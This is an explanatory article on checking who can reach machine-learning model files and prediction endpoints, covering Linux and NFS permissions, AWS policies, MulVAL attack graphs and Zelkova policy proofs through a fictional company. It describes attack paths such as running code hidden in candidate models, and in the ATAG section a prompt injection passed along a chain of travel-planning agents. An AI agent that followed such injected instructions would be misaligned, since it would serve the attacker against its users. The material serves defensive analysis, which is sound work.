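# Who can reach a machine-learning model: modelling and checking access to model files and prediction endpoints

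## What decides who can reach a model

A trained machine-learning model is a set of numbers, stored in one or more files, and the code that uses them to turn an input into an output. An organisation that uses a model stores the files, runs a program that loads them, and gives that program a network address where other software can send inputs and receive outputs. The model can therefore be reached in two ways, by reading its files or by sending requests to the program.

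Several sets of rules govern access to model files and prediction endpoints, and different people tend to write them. A systems administrator sets permissions on files, a cloud team writes policies for accounts and storage, and whoever runs the network decides which machines may connect to which. Each set can look right to its author even when the combination lets in someone nobody meant to admit. *Reachability* depends on all the rules together. A principal (a person, program or machine identity that asks for access) can reach a model if some permitted sequence of steps leads from the principal to the model.

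### From stored file to prediction endpoint

*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) lists fifteen components of a production system, most of them concerned with data and training. Three hold or run the finished model: the trained model file; the model repository, often called a registry, which stores models with their versions and settings; and the serving component, which loads a model and returns predictions. The serving component usually runs in a container, a packaged program that starts from a stored image. A model artifact is any stored file that holds a model or part of one, such as the weights, a small fine-tuning adapter that modifies them, or a container image with the weights inside. The prediction endpoint is the network address that accepts inputs and returns outputs.

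Acme, a fictional company, keeps its models in a cloud storage bucket (a named container for files) called `acme-models`. The folder `production/` holds released weights, and `candidates/` holds models that researchers want to try. A model server copies weights from the bucket to its own disk and answers requests on port 8000. A gateway, a separate program on a separate machine, forwards customers' requests from the internet to the server. Researchers work in a hosted notebook, a web page where they write and run code. Like the systems that Bitton and colleagues describe, Acme tests new models on a small share of live traffic, so the server also loads models from `candidates/`.

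Anyone who can read `production/` can copy the weights and run the model on other hardware, where Acme's gateway does not log or limit requests. Anyone who can read the copy on the server's disk, which the bucket's rules do not cover, can do the same. Revoking read permission later does not affect copies already made.

Write access to model files can give an intruder more than read access does. Some model formats include executable code, and NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, a widely used serving program, runs that code when it loads the model. According to NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Considerations*, the code has the same access to files, credentials and the network as the process that runs it, and Triton does not sandbox it. The *Security* guide for vLLM, an open-source server for language models, warns that vLLM loads its cache files without checking their integrity, and that a person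 who can write to the cache directory may also be able to run code on the server.

A caller gets only outputs, but some outputs reveal more than others. Bitton and colleagues distinguish callers who receive a probability for every possible answer from callers who see only the final decision. A caller may also learn about other callers. When several tenants (customers who share the same infrastructure) use one vLLM server, it can reuse work across prompts that begin alike, so a quicker reply suggests that someone else has already sent the same opening words. The vLLM project cites research in which eight matching tokens (a few words) allowed almost perfect detection, with a score of 0.99 where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Operators can stop this sharing by setting a secret value for each tenant, but vLLM leaves that off by default.

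### Prediction requests and management requests

Authentication establishes which principal is making a request, and authorisation decides whether that principal may do what it asks. Model servers often do some authentication but little authorisation. This matters because the same server usually accepts two very different kinds of request: prediction requests, which send an input and get an output back, and management requests, which list, load, copy or delete models. The set of management requests is called the management API.

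In vLLM, an operator can set an API key, a secret string that callers must include, but vLLM checks it only on addresses with certain prefixes, chiefly `/v1`. Other addresses on the same server can pause generation, replace the model's weights, or run the same predictions as the protected addresses. Anyone who can reach these other addresses over the network can use them without a key.

The key also gives its holders too much access. If an operator has enabled adapter loading at run time, a customer can use the same key to request a completion or to load an adapter that changes the model's behaviour. vLLM advises operators to restrict adapter loading to trusted administrators and to put the server behind a reverse proxy that forwards only requests to listed addresses.

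TorchServe, from the PyTorch project, has a cleaner design. It takes predictions on port 8080 and management requests on port 8081, and PyTorch's *Token authorization API* describes a separate key for each. Model registration and deletion are off until an operator enables them, according to PyTorch's *Management API*. But PyTorch's *TorchServe REST API* now carries a notice that TorchServe is no longer actively maintained and has no security patches planned.

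Other servers leave authorisation to a separate component. OpenVINO's *Security Considerations* states that OpenVINO Model Server has no access restrictions on its endpoints and recommends a reverse proxy or load balancer for user authorisation. NVIDIA likewise expects a gateway to authorise requests before they reach Triton, although Triton can also require a shared secret for chosen categories of request.

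Triton's model control setting determines whether write access to the model repository is enough to change the models on a running server. In the default mode, `none`, the server loads its models at start-up and keeps them. In `explicit` mode, it loads and unloads them on request. In `poll` mode, it checks the repository for changes and loads what it finds, so anyone who can write a file there can in effect issue a management request without connecting to the server.

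### File permissions

On Linux, every file has an owner, a group and nine permission bits, which set whether the owner, members of the group and everyone else can read, write or execute the file. Acme's server keeps its local copy of the weights in a file with the bits `rw-r-----`. The server runs under the account `serve`, which owns the file and can read and write it. Operations staff can read it because they belong to the file's group, `ops`. Other accounts can't read or write it.

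An access-control list (ACL) adds entries for named users and further groups. Gruenbacher (2002), in *acl(5)*, the Linux manual page on the subject, sets out the order in which the system checks them:

1. If the requester owns the file, only the owner's entry counts.
2. Otherwise, if an entry names the requester, only that entry counts, and a separate entry called the mask caps what it can grant.
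3. Otherwise, if any of the requester's groups match, one matching group entry must grant the request, again under the mask.
4. The entry for everyone else applies only if nothing above it matched.

Suppose the other members of Lisa's group, `ops`, can read the weights file, but the file has an entry in Lisa's name with no permissions. Lisa cannot read the file because the check stops at that entry. Denying a whole group access this way is less reliable. Gruenbacher calls it bad practice because helper programs can let a process drop its group membership, after which the system applies the entry for everyone else.

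All of this depends on the system identifying the user correctly, which is much less safe to assume on network file shares, where many machines use one directory. With NFS, the usual Unix system for such shares, the administrator lists the client machines that may mount the directory. According to *exports(5)*, the server then checks file permissions against the user and group numbers that the client machine sends with each request, and the default security setting has no cryptographic protection. Red Hat's *File permissions on exported file systems* notes that two people with the same user number on different client machines can therefore modify each other's files.

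By default, an NFS server treats requests from a client's root user, the administrator's account, as coming from an anonymous user. But *exports(5)* notes that this doesn't protect any other account, however sensitive. If Acme put its weights on such a share, an administrator of any permitted client could create a local account with the same user number as `serve` and read them. Requiring Kerberos, which authenticates users cryptographically, would prevent this.

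### Identity policies

The main rules in a cloud account are identity policies, which allow or deny named actions on named resources. In Amazon Web Services (AWS), a request fails if no Allow matches it (an implicit deny), and a matching Deny overrides any Allow, as AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* explains.

Acme's notebook runs under the identity `notebook-role`. Its policy has one Allow, for reading and writing files anywhere in `acme-models`, and one Deny, for every action on files under `production/`. If a colleague later attaches a policy that allows reading every bucket in the account, the Deny still prevents the notebook from reading files under `production/`. If Acme had instead left that folder out of the Allow, without a Deny, the colleague's policy would have let the notebook read those files.

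The bucket can have its own policy. Within a single account, an Allow in either the bucket's policy or the policies on `notebook-role` is enough unless one of them contains a Deny, according to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*. An auditor who reads only the role's policies can therefore miss access granted by the bucket's policy.

A role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on temporarily. According to AWS's *IAM roles*, every role needs a permissions policy, which lists what the role may do, and a trust policy, which lists who may take it on. Whoever takes on the role receives short-lived credentials instead of a password. A role can also take on another role, which AWS calls role chaining. AWS limits a chained session to one hour, which is long enough to copy many model files.

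### Network rules

A server's bind address determines which network interfaces it listens on. According to *ip(7)*, the Linux manual page on the internet protocol, 127.0.0.1 always refers to the local machine, and 0.0.0.0 binds the server to every interface the machine has. Acme's server uses 0.0.0.0 because the gateway runs on another machine and could not connect otherwise.

That choice makes the firewall carry the weight. On AWS the usual firewall is the security group, a list of permitted connections that applies to the machines associated with it. A new group lets nothing in and everything out, according to AWS's *Security group rules*. Acme gives the server's group a single inbound rule, which admits connections to port 8000 from machines in the gateway's group. The notebook belongs to neither group, so its connections fail. (Companies that run containers on Kubernetes write network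 policies for a similar purpose.)

Security groups have no deny rules, and when a machine has several groups, AWS adds their rules together. Security groups therefore have no equivalent of the exception for Lisa or the Deny on `production/`. To close an opening, an administrator has to find and remove every rule that creates it.

A rule about port 8000 also doesn't distinguish prediction requests from management requests. It admits both from the gateway, and only the gateway's own list of forwarded addresses separates them. Port 8000 may not be the only open port, either. The vLLM project warns that PyTorch's distributed-computing component, which vLLM uses even on a single machine, can open a listener on all network interfaces, and that vLLM cannot control this. The project advises blocking every incoming connection except those to the API server's port.

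### Reach through another program

A principal who cannot read a file may still control a program that can. Hardy's 1980s essay *The Confused Deputy* gives the classic account, describing an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics, and the company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one named the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, which was valid, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

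Hardy argues that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when someone later gave the compiler the extra permission. The compiler then held authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and had no way to state which one it was using for a given file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises access to it. The user would have had to supply a token for the billing file, and would not have had one. Most systems that now serve models still use names and access lists instead, though signed links to cloud files are a partial exception, with problems of their own. The problem Hardy described also remains, and AWS's *The confused deputy problem* defines it as a case where an entity without permission can coerce a more privileged one into acting.

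A prediction request can be enough to make a server connect to a machine that the caller cannot reach. Some models accept images, and a caller may supply the image as a web address for the server to fetch. vLLM's documentation warns that, unless the operator restricts the permitted domains, a caller can give an address inside the private network and the server will connect to it.

Cloud roles are another route to access. SageMaker, AWS's machine-learning service, runs notebooks, training jobs and models under "execution roles". A user who starts a job must name its role, which requires a permission called PassRole. AWS's *How to use SageMaker AI execution roles* gives a sample policy for a notebook that starts jobs. The policy allows reading, writing and deleting files in any storage bucket. A tighter version limits those actions to particular files, but still lets the notebook pass any role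 to SageMaker. Every execution role has the same trust policy, which lets SageMaker use the role. If the account contains another execution role with wider access to storage, the notebook can start a job under it, and the list of files no longer limits what the notebook's user can read.

Working out who can reach a model therefore requires considering control as well as permission. A principal can reach a model if it can read, write or call the model directly, or if it can control another principal that can reach it. These chains can be any length, and programs such as MulVAL derive them from lists of facts about files and networks.

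### Acme's intended access, and one path nobody intended

Acme's design needs one more principal, a release job that copies a model from `candidates/` to `production/` after a review. The intended access is as follows.

| Principal | Identity | `production/` | `candidates/` | Port 8000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | a key that the gateway checks | none | none | predictions, through the gateway |
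| Gateway | `gateway-role` | none | none | predictions |
| Model server | `serving-role` in the cloud, `serve` on its own machine | read | read | listens |
| Operations staff | accounts in the group `ops` | read the server's local copy | none | management, from the server's machine |
| Research notebook | `notebook-role` | none | read and write | none |
| Release job | `release-role` | read and write | read | none |

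The notebook's row looks safe. An explicit Deny keeps it from the released weights, and the security group keeps it from port 8000. Yet its user can get at those weights in two steps:

1. The user saves a model that contains code to `candidates/`, which `notebook-role` permits and which is part of a researcher's job.
2. The server finds the new model, loads it and runs its code under `serving-role`, which can read `production/`.

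The Deny has no effect because it applies to `notebook-role`, and the request now comes from `serving-role`. The code runs as `serve`, so it can also read the copy on the server's disk. Because Acme never changed the security group's default outbound rule, the code can send what it reads to any address on the internet.

The path works only if the server executes code from its model folder and loads new models without review. NVIDIA warns about running such code and leaves polling, which loads new models automatically, off by default. Acme must therefore have turned polling on, presumably so that researchers wouldn't have to wait. Turning it off, or accepting only model formats that contain no code, would block the path at step two. Running candidate models on a second server, on its own machine and under a role that cannot read `production/`, would too. That is probably the better fix, because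 researchers could keep testing models as they do now. Blocking outbound traffic alone would make the weights harder to copy out, but the researcher's code could still read them.

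## How MulVAL derives access to a model from facts about files and networks

A careful reader can find a two-step path through Acme's table. Searching by hand is impractical on a network with hundreds of machines, each with its own file permissions and open ports, so researchers have written programs to do it. The most cited is MulVAL (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005), which takes a list of facts about a network, applies general rules about how intruders move, and works out every access that follows. It dates from a time of office networks and shared file servers, before cloud identity policies existed, but it handles chains of files and network connections well.

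### Facts and rules

MulVAL's facts and rules are written in Datalog, a small logic language. A fact is a name followed by arguments in brackets. For example, `hacl(internet, webServer, tcp, 80)` means that the network lets traffic from the internet reach port 80 on the web server. `hacl` stands for host access-control list. Each `hacl` fact describes one connection that any firewalls and routers between the two machines, taken together, allow.

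A rule produces new facts from old ones:

```
netAccess(P, Target, Protocol, Port) :-
    execCode(P, Source, Privilege),
    hacl(Source, Target, Protocol, Port).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and the comma between conditions means "and". Words that start with a capital letter are variables, which can take any value but must keep the same value throughout the rule. Under this rule, a principal `P` can send traffic to a port on a target machine if `P` can run code on some source machine and the network lets the source connect to that port. In MulVAL, primitive facts come from the input and derived facts come from the rules. A derived fact can satisfy a condition in another rule, so rules can form chains.

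The 2005 version had 24 rules. One covers NFS, the Unix file-sharing system:

```
accessFile(P, Server, Mode, Folder) :-
    malicious(P),
    execCode(P, Client, root),
    nfsExport(Server, Folder, Mode, Client),
    hacl(Client, Server, rpc, 100003).
```

The number 100003 identifies NFS traffic. Under the rule, an intruder with full control of a client machine can read or write whatever the server exports to that client. The analyst decides whom to treat as malicious in the condition `malicious(P)`. Ou and colleagues added the rule because system administrators told them that NFS had contributed to many intrusions.

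A scanner on each machine supplies the facts about software, and a firewall-management tool can supply the `hacl` entries. Administrators enter who has an account on which machine, which machine and folder hold each piece of data, and who may access what. MulVAL then derives every possible access and reports any that the administrators have not allowed.

Ou and colleagues ran MulVAL on part of a real network with about seven hundred users. The scanner found four known flaws on the workstations, but only one, in an image library, let an outsider in. The other three required an account on the machine, which only trusted people had. The administrators fixed the image library and left the other flaws because fixing them would have meant restarting machines that people were using.

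### Attack graphs, and why derivation is fast

An administrator can't tell what to fix from a list of derived facts, so Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006, *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*) made MulVAL record each use of a rule and assemble the records into a logical attack graph. The graph is a tuple (*N*ᵣ, *N*ₚ, *N*d, *E*, *L*, *G*). *N*ᵣ holds the uses of rules, *N*ₚ the primitive facts and *N*d the derived facts. The edges *E* connect each derived fact to the rule uses that produce it, and each rule use to the facts it needs. *L* labels the nodes, and *G* is the derived fact that represents the intruder's goal.

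Each use of a rule is an AND node, because all its conditions must hold, and each derived fact is an OR node, because any one way of deriving it is enough. In the paper's example, an intruder who controls a web server wants to change files on a file server. The intruder can exploit a flaw in the file server's software, or write to the files directly if the file server exports them to the web server with write permission. An administrator who fixes only the flaw removes one branch under an OR node, and the intruder can still change the files through the export.

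Earlier tools built a different kind of graph, in which each node described the whole network at one moment, including everything the intruder had gained so far. With 30 privileges that an intruder might or might not hold, there are 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion. MulVAL needs at most 30 derived facts for the same privileges. When Ou and colleagues ran one of the earlier tools on a network of 10 machines with five flaws each, it took about 15 minutes to produce a graph with 10 million edges.

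MulVAL can avoid this because it assumes that an intruder never loses access already gained. Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik (2002), in *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis*, called this assumption monotonicity and showed that it reduces the problem's complexity from exponential to polynomial. The order of the steps doesn't matter, so the program can keep adding facts until no rule produces a new one. It also stores each fact only once, which prevents an endless loop when two rules use each other's results.

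The number of derivation steps depends on the rule with the most possible combinations of machines. In MulVAL this is the `netAccess` rule above, which involves a source and a target. *N* machines form at most *N*² such pairs, so the number of steps grows with the square of the number of machines. A network of 1,000 machines has up to a million pairs for each protocol and port. In the 2005 tests, the reasoning took 3.85 seconds for 1,000 machines and 15.8 seconds for 2,000, excluding the time for scans.

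MulVAL's monotonicity assumption, that attackers never lose access they have gained, isn't quite true of cloud access, where a role's credentials expire. But it matters little when asking who can read a model, because an intruder who has copied the weights keeps the copy. The compact graph can still contain a huge number of separate routes, and MulVAL's original method of printing them one by one failed on a real network of 20 machines.

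### Rules for reaching a model

To the original MulVAL, a file of weights is just another file. Bitton and colleagues extended the tool in 2021 with facts for the parts of a machine-learning system and rules for attacks on it. Their printed listings are not consistent: the fact that describes a model has five, six or seven arguments depending on the listing, and the name for query access ends in 3, 4 or 5. With one name for each thing, and only the arguments that affect access, the rule for reading a model is:

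```
modelAccess(P, Model, read) :-
    malicious(P),
    model(Model, Host, Folder),
    accessFile(P, Host, read, Folder).
```

A hostile principal has read access to a model if the model is in a folder on some host and the principal can read that folder. The rule for sending requests is:

```
queryAccess(P, Model, Type) :-
    malicious(P),
    predictionService(Model, Host, Protocol, Port, Type),
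    netAccess(P, Host, Protocol, Port),
    hostAcl(Host, Protocol, Port).
```

Here, a prediction service must offer the model on some port, the principal must have network access to that port, and the host's own access list must permit the connection. `Type` records whether the principal sees scores or only decisions.

Both rules build on the older ones. MulVAL can derive `accessFile` from a badly configured file share and `netAccess` from a machine the intruder has already taken over, so an analyst doesn't have to describe those routes again for models.

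Bitton and colleagues demonstrated the extension on a small fictional company and scored each path's risk as its likelihood of success multiplied by its impact. On one path, the attacker poses as a customer and sends queries until the model gets a crafted input wrong. This path has a likelihood of 0.6 and an impact of 0.33, so its risk is about 0.2. On the other, the attacker takes over a web server, breaks into the database behind it and alters the training data. This takes three exploits, so the likelihood is 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35, or about 0.15. The impact is 0.66, so the risk is about 0.1. The query path therefore ranks first, although the other would do more damage.

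These likelihoods come from a lookup table that assigns each flaw 0.35, 0.61 or 0.71 according to a coarse rating, so the second decimal place means little. Any fact that isn't a flaw gets a likelihood of 1, which is sensible because a folder exported to the wrong machine is always open to that machine.

### Acme's file share, worked by hand

Suppose Acme adds a second model server. To avoid keeping two copies of the weights, an administrator puts them in the folder `/models` on a file server and shares the folder over NFS. Only the two model servers need it, but the administrator exports it to every machine on the internal network, including the research notebook. Eight facts describe the relevant part of the network.

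| | Fact | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `malicious(intruder)` | The analysis treats this principal as hostile |
| 2 | `located(intruder, internet)` | The intruder starts on the internet |
| 3 | `hacl(internet, notebook, tcp, 443)` | The internet can reach the notebook's web page |
| 4 | `networkService(notebook, webApp, tcp, 443, root)` | The notebook program listens there, with full control of its machine |
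| 5 | `vulExists(notebook, webApp, remoteExploit)` | A flaw in that program lets a remote caller run code |
| 6 | `hacl(notebook, fileServer, rpc, 100003)` | The notebook can send NFS traffic to the file server |
| 7 | `nfsExport(fileServer, '/models', read, notebook)` | The file server lets the notebook read the folder |
| 8 | `model(acmeModel, fileServer, '/models')` | The weights are in that folder |

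Fact 5 can be a hypothetical flaw, so an administrator can use MulVAL to check what would happen if somebody found one. On a simulated network of 1,000 machines with 20 kinds of program, Ou and colleagues could test every possible single flaw in 12 seconds and every pair in 273 seconds.

The derivation takes four steps:

1. The intruder is on the internet, and the internet can reach the notebook. Facts 2 and 3 give `netAccess(intruder, notebook, tcp, 443)`.
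2. The program on that port has a flaw and runs as root. Facts 1, 4 and 5, with step 1, give `execCode(intruder, notebook, root)`.
3. The notebook can reach the file server, which exports the folder to it. Facts 1, 6 and 7, with step 2, give `accessFile(intruder, fileServer, read, '/models')`.
4. The weights are in that folder. Facts 1 and 8, with step 3, give `modelAccess(intruder, acmeModel, read)`.

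Suppose the administrator now restricts the export to the two model servers, which deletes fact 7. Steps 1 and 2 still hold, so the intruder still controls the notebook. Step 3 fails because one condition of the NFS rule is no longer met, and no other rule yields `accessFile` for that folder. Step 4 depends on step 3, so it fails too, and MulVAL no longer derives a path to the model.

Deleting fact 5 would also stop this intruder, but it is a worse repair because a researcher who already has root on the notebook starts at step 2 and needs no flaw. Every remaining fact on that path is ordinary configuration, so Bitton and colleagues' method would give it a likelihood of 1.

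Narrowing the export protects the folder only if the export is the intruder's only route to it. Suppose the file server's software has a remotely exploitable flaw, and the notebook can reach the port where that software listens. The intruder can then take over the file server from the notebook and read the folder there. `accessFile` becomes an OR node with two branches, and deleting fact 7 removes only one of them.

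The query rule is harder to apply to Acme. Customers reach port 8000 through the gateway, but MulVAL's `netAccess` rule lets a principal pass through a machine only by running code on it. If the analyst lists the model server as the host of the prediction service, MulVAL wrongly concludes that customers cannot query the model. If the analyst lists the gateway instead, MulVAL concludes that everyone on the internet can, because the rule has no condition for the key that the gateway checks. The rule also has no condition for the kind of request, so MulVAL derives the same access for a principal who can reach the port whether the server accepts only prediction requests there or also accepts requests to replace the model.

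### How hard is it to get the model file?

Bitton and colleagues also asked eight experts in security and machine-learning attacks which capabilities are hardest for an attacker to obtain. The experts compared two items at a time on a nine-level scale and revised any answers that contradicted one another. Their agreement was 0.75, where 1 is perfect and anything above 0.6 counts as strong. They judged access to the deployed model file the hardest capability to obtain, and access to training data was also rated hard. They considered it easy to get similar data from elsewhere or tamper with what a sensor records.

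Later incidents make the first of those judgements look doubtful. Microsoft's AI researchers published a storage link alongside open-source code, and until 2023 anyone who found the link could read and overwrite model files. Security researchers have also used a deployed model's cloud identity to copy models on Google's Vertex AI. Acme's shared folder is a similar case, because a single export setting opens it to every machine inside the company.

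The experts may well have been right about a typical, well-guarded file, but the scoring system applies their opinion to every organisation. It treats an attack as less severe if the attack requires something hard to obtain, so the highest scores went to attacks that need only a prediction endpoint, such as rebuilding a model from its answers. A company that ranked its problems this way could put an unprotected folder of weights near the bottom. The derivation is a better guide because it starts from that company's own settings.

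### Missing facts

The accuracy of a derivation depends on the facts that go into it, and one experiment measured how much. *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool* (Sommestad and Sandström, 2015) compared MulVAL's predictions with the results of an exercise in which two teams of Swedish security specialists attacked eight imaginary organisations for 48 hours. The teams used only public tools and tried to take full control of 199 machines. MulVAL used the real firewall rules and the output of a commercial vulnerability scanner.

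| MulVAL's prediction | Machines compromised | Machines not compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Full control possible | 6 | 74 |
| Full control impossible | 34 | 85 |

The 74 machines in the top row are weak evidence of error, because the teams' failure to take over a machine in two days doesn't prove that an attack is impossible. The 34 below them are real errors, because MulVAL classified them as safe and the teams took them over. The teams took over 29% of the 119 machines MulVAL classified as safe, compared with 8% of those it classified as vulnerable.

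In all 34 cases, the scanner had missed the flaw that the teams used. When Sommestad and Sandström added the missing flaws by hand, MulVAL got only 7 of the 34 right. For the other 27, it predicted that an intruder could run code only as an ordinary user, because its rules did not let a remote flaw give full control directly. With both problems corrected, it predicted all 40 successful attacks.

These errors concern software flaws. The facts about firewalls and machines came from configuration files and caused no comparable problems. An analysis of who may read a folder would probably be more accurate, because it depends mostly on settings that a program can look up, but the experiment did not test this.

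MulVAL can also miss access to model files. An administrator has to specify where each piece of data is, so if a researcher has left a second copy of the weights in a home directory and the administrator has not listed it, MulVAL will not report who can read it. The 2005 version also lacked rules for flaws that leak or alter data without giving the intruder control of a program. It would not have derived access to the weights from a flaw that lets a caller download any file from a model server, even though such a flaw is enough to steal them.

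### Keeping the rules up to date

New kinds of system need new rules, although Ou and colleagues expected their rules to need few changes because each describes a general method of attack and individual flaws are entered as facts. In *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage*, Tayouri, Baum and colleagues (2022) searched 938 publications that mention MulVAL and found 38 that extend it. Together with the original, these define 257 attack rules. Bitton and colleagues' extension accounts for 53 of them in the survey's table and 54 in its text.

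Combining the extensions takes work because they use the same names for different things. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) adapts MulVAL to applications built from several AI agents, programs in which a language model decides what to do and which tools to use. In the original rules, `execCode` means that an intruder can run code on a machine, but in ATAG it means that an agent has a certain tool. ATAG also uses `hacl` to describe a channel between two agents. Loading both sets of rules together would therefore give meaningless results.

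ATAG does cover a route to a model that the query rule above misses. One of its test cases is a travel planner with three agents in sequence. An attacker inserts an instruction into the request that the first agent receives. The first agent passes it to the second, which fetches a web page that the attacker controls, and the third writes the page's false recommendations into the itinerary. The attacker never connects to the third agent's model, but still chooses part of its input. ATAG derives this route from the links between the agents and from a database of known weaknesses, which had 44 records when the paper appeared.

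Language models can write some of the rules. In *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting. Towards Neuro-Symbolic Vulnerability Hunting*, Stevanovic and Wachter (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o to turn descriptions of attack techniques into Datalog rules, and converted the output of three current scanners into facts. They tried the system on 54 web-security exercises. It found a path to the goal in every exercise, but on average the paths included only 53.7% of the kinds of flaw the exercise involved, and 83.9% of the paths were irrelevant. Newer models may do better. The researchers still had to inspect the rules by hand, and a wrong rule would give wrong answers on every network that matched it.

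### Cloud roles

MulVAL's rules have no concept of a cloud role. The cloud extensions in Tayouri and colleagues' survey deal mainly with virtual machines, for example when customers share a machine image or the same hardware. None of the rules above would find the two-step path that gives an Acme researcher the released weights. An analyst could add two rules that do:

```
actsAs(P, Role) :-
    canWrite(P, Folder),
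    loadsCodeFrom(Server, Folder),
    runsAs(Server, Role).

modelAccess(P, Model, read) :-
    actsAs(P, Role),
    mayRead(Role, Folder),
    storedIn(Model, Folder).
```

The researcher can write to `candidates/`, the server loads code from there, and the server runs as `serving-role`, so the researcher can act as `serving-role`. That role may read `production/`, which holds the released model, so the researcher can read the model. If Acme turns polling off, the `loadsCodeFrom` fact no longer holds, and MulVAL can no longer derive either conclusion.

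Recent work on cloud permissions follows chains like this without MulVAL. *Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms* (2025) represents permissions as a hypergraph, a graph in which one edge can join more than two things, and traces paths such as from a user to a developer role to a storage bucket. *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities* (2026) models how the risk from machine identities' privileges changes over time. According to *SkyEye* (2025), the cloud-security tool CloudFox lists which roles trust which others and what each may do, but an analyst must work out the multi-step paths by hand.

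Getting a fact like `mayRead(Role, Folder)` is harder, because on AWS it depends on every Allow and Deny that applies to the role and the bucket. MulVAL can handle a Deny because it already uses "not" when it compares derived access with what the administrators allow. Patterns and conditions are more difficult because a Datalog rule matches one exact value against another. For example, a policy may cover every file whose name starts with `production/`, but only for requests from certain network addresses. Someone would have to expand that policy into separate facts for each file and address, or pass that part of the question to an SMT solver, such as the one behind AWS's Zelkova, which can reason about the pattern itself.

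## How Zelkova proves who can read a bucket of model files

AWS built Zelkova to work out what a policy allows when it contains many patterns and exceptions. Zelkova translates the policy into a logical formula and passes it to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any combination of strings, numbers and similar values makes a formula true. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes the tool.

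### From policy to formula

A request to AWS has a principal *p*, an action *a* and a resource *r*, along with details such as the caller's network address. Zelkova turns each statement in a policy into a formula over these variables. The formula is true when *p*, *a* and *r* each match something the statement lists and all the statement's conditions hold. Zelkova then joins the statements together:

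```
(Allow1 ∨ Allow2 ∨ ...) ∧ ¬(Deny1 ∨ Deny2 ∨ ...)
```

The symbol ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The formula is true when at least one Allow matches the request and no Deny does, which is how AWS evaluates a policy.

To check that the policy on Acme's `notebook-role` never lets the notebook read released weights, Zelkova can add the requirement that *r* starts with `acme-models/production/` and look for a solution. No solution exists because the policy's Deny matches every such *r*.

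Even careful policy authors can misread a condition. Backes and colleagues describe a message queue that should accept messages only from a source called `mytopic`. With the operator `ArnEquals`, a request must name a matching source. With `ForAllValues:ArnEquals`, the source has to match only if the request names one, so anyone can send messages to the queue by leaving the source out. The two policies look almost identical, but Zelkova correctly classifies only the second as open to the world.

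### A missing slash

Suppose Acme gives some of its models away. It puts them in a new folder, `public/`, and keeps models awaiting a release decision in `public-candidates/`. An administrator writes a bucket policy with one statement, which allows everyone to read `acme-models/public*`. The administrator means only the folder `public/`, but `*` matches any characters, so the policy also lets everyone read the models in `public-candidates/`.

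The policy's formula *P* and the intended rule *B* are:

```
P:  a = "s3:GetObject" ∧ r startsWith "acme-models/public"
B:  a = "s3:GetObject" ∧ r startsWith "acme-models/public/"
```

Neither formula mentions *p*, because both apply to everyone. The policy is safe if *P* implies *B*, meaning that *B* permits every request that *P* permits. The solver looks for an exception, a request that makes *P* true and *B* false:

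```
a = "s3:GetObject"
∧ r startsWith "acme-models/public"
∧ ¬(r startsWith "acme-models/public/")
```

It finds one:

```
p = anonymous
a = "s3:GetObject"
r = "acme-models/public-candidates/v7.safetensors"
```

A solution like this is called a witness. In this example, the witness is a stranger's request for the weights of an unreleased model, which the policy allows.

The corrected pattern is `acme-models/public/*`. The formula now requires *r* to start with `acme-models/public/` and also not to start with it. No string can do both, so the solver reports that no solution exists. That result covers every principal and every possible file name, including names of files that don't exist yet. Adding a Deny for `public-candidates/` would be a worse repair, because it would block this witness but the solver would find another, such as a file in `public-old/`.

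The solver works without a list of the files in the bucket, so it could also have returned a name that matches no real file. Acme could add its actual file names to the formula so that the witness names a file someone can download today. In 2018, Zelkova gave users only the answer, without a witness, and Backes and colleagues listed returning a concrete request as future work.

Simpler checks would probably miss this mistake. A program that flags any statement open to everyone would flag the correct policy too, because Acme does want to publish the models in `public/`. An administrator testing individual requests would have to think to try a name like `public-candidates`. Testing every request is impossible because there are about 10¹² possible AWS account numbers and 2¹²⁸ possible IPv6 internet addresses.

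### Comparing two policies

The rule *B* is an ordinary policy, so an administrator can state a requirement in the language they already use for permissions. Zelkova checks the implication in both directions and reports whether the first policy is less permissive than the second, more permissive, equivalent or incomparable, which means that each allows something the other doesn't. Acme's corrected policy is less permissive than the original.

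Backes and colleagues add a statement to *B* that allows everything the check isn't about. Without it, *P* would no longer imply *B* if Acme's bucket policy also let the release job write to `production/`, even though nothing would be wrong. In their example, a university wants people to read course files only from its own network. The bound allows reads from that network and every other action from anywhere, so only a read from outside the network can violate it.

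Reversing the implication tests whether a policy still grants access that someone needs. Acme could use this to confirm that `serving-role` can still read `production/` after someone edits the policy. GuardDuty, AWS's threat-detection service, similarly uses Zelkova to check that a new customer's policy grants the permissions GuardDuty needs.

### How hard is the solver's problem?

Wildcards make the problem PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with input size. Every known method takes exponential time on some inputs.

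Most real patterns are much easier than that. With one or two `*` wildcards, Zelkova can usually test how a string starts, how it ends and what it contains. Even then it has to exclude overlaps: `abc` starts with `ab` and ends with `bc`, but it doesn't match `ab*bc`. More complicated patterns need regular expressions, a general notation for sets of strings, and these can defeat good solvers. Backes and colleagues found that neither Z3 nor CVC4, two widely used solvers, could tell whether any string matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`. (None does.)

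AWS therefore wrote a third solver for such cases. Zelkova runs all three at once and takes the first answer. In a million checks that had a solution, AWS's own solver was fastest only 525 times, but in those cases the other two would often never have finished.

In 2018, Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds, and AWS services called it between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. By 2022, AWS was generating a billion solver queries a day.

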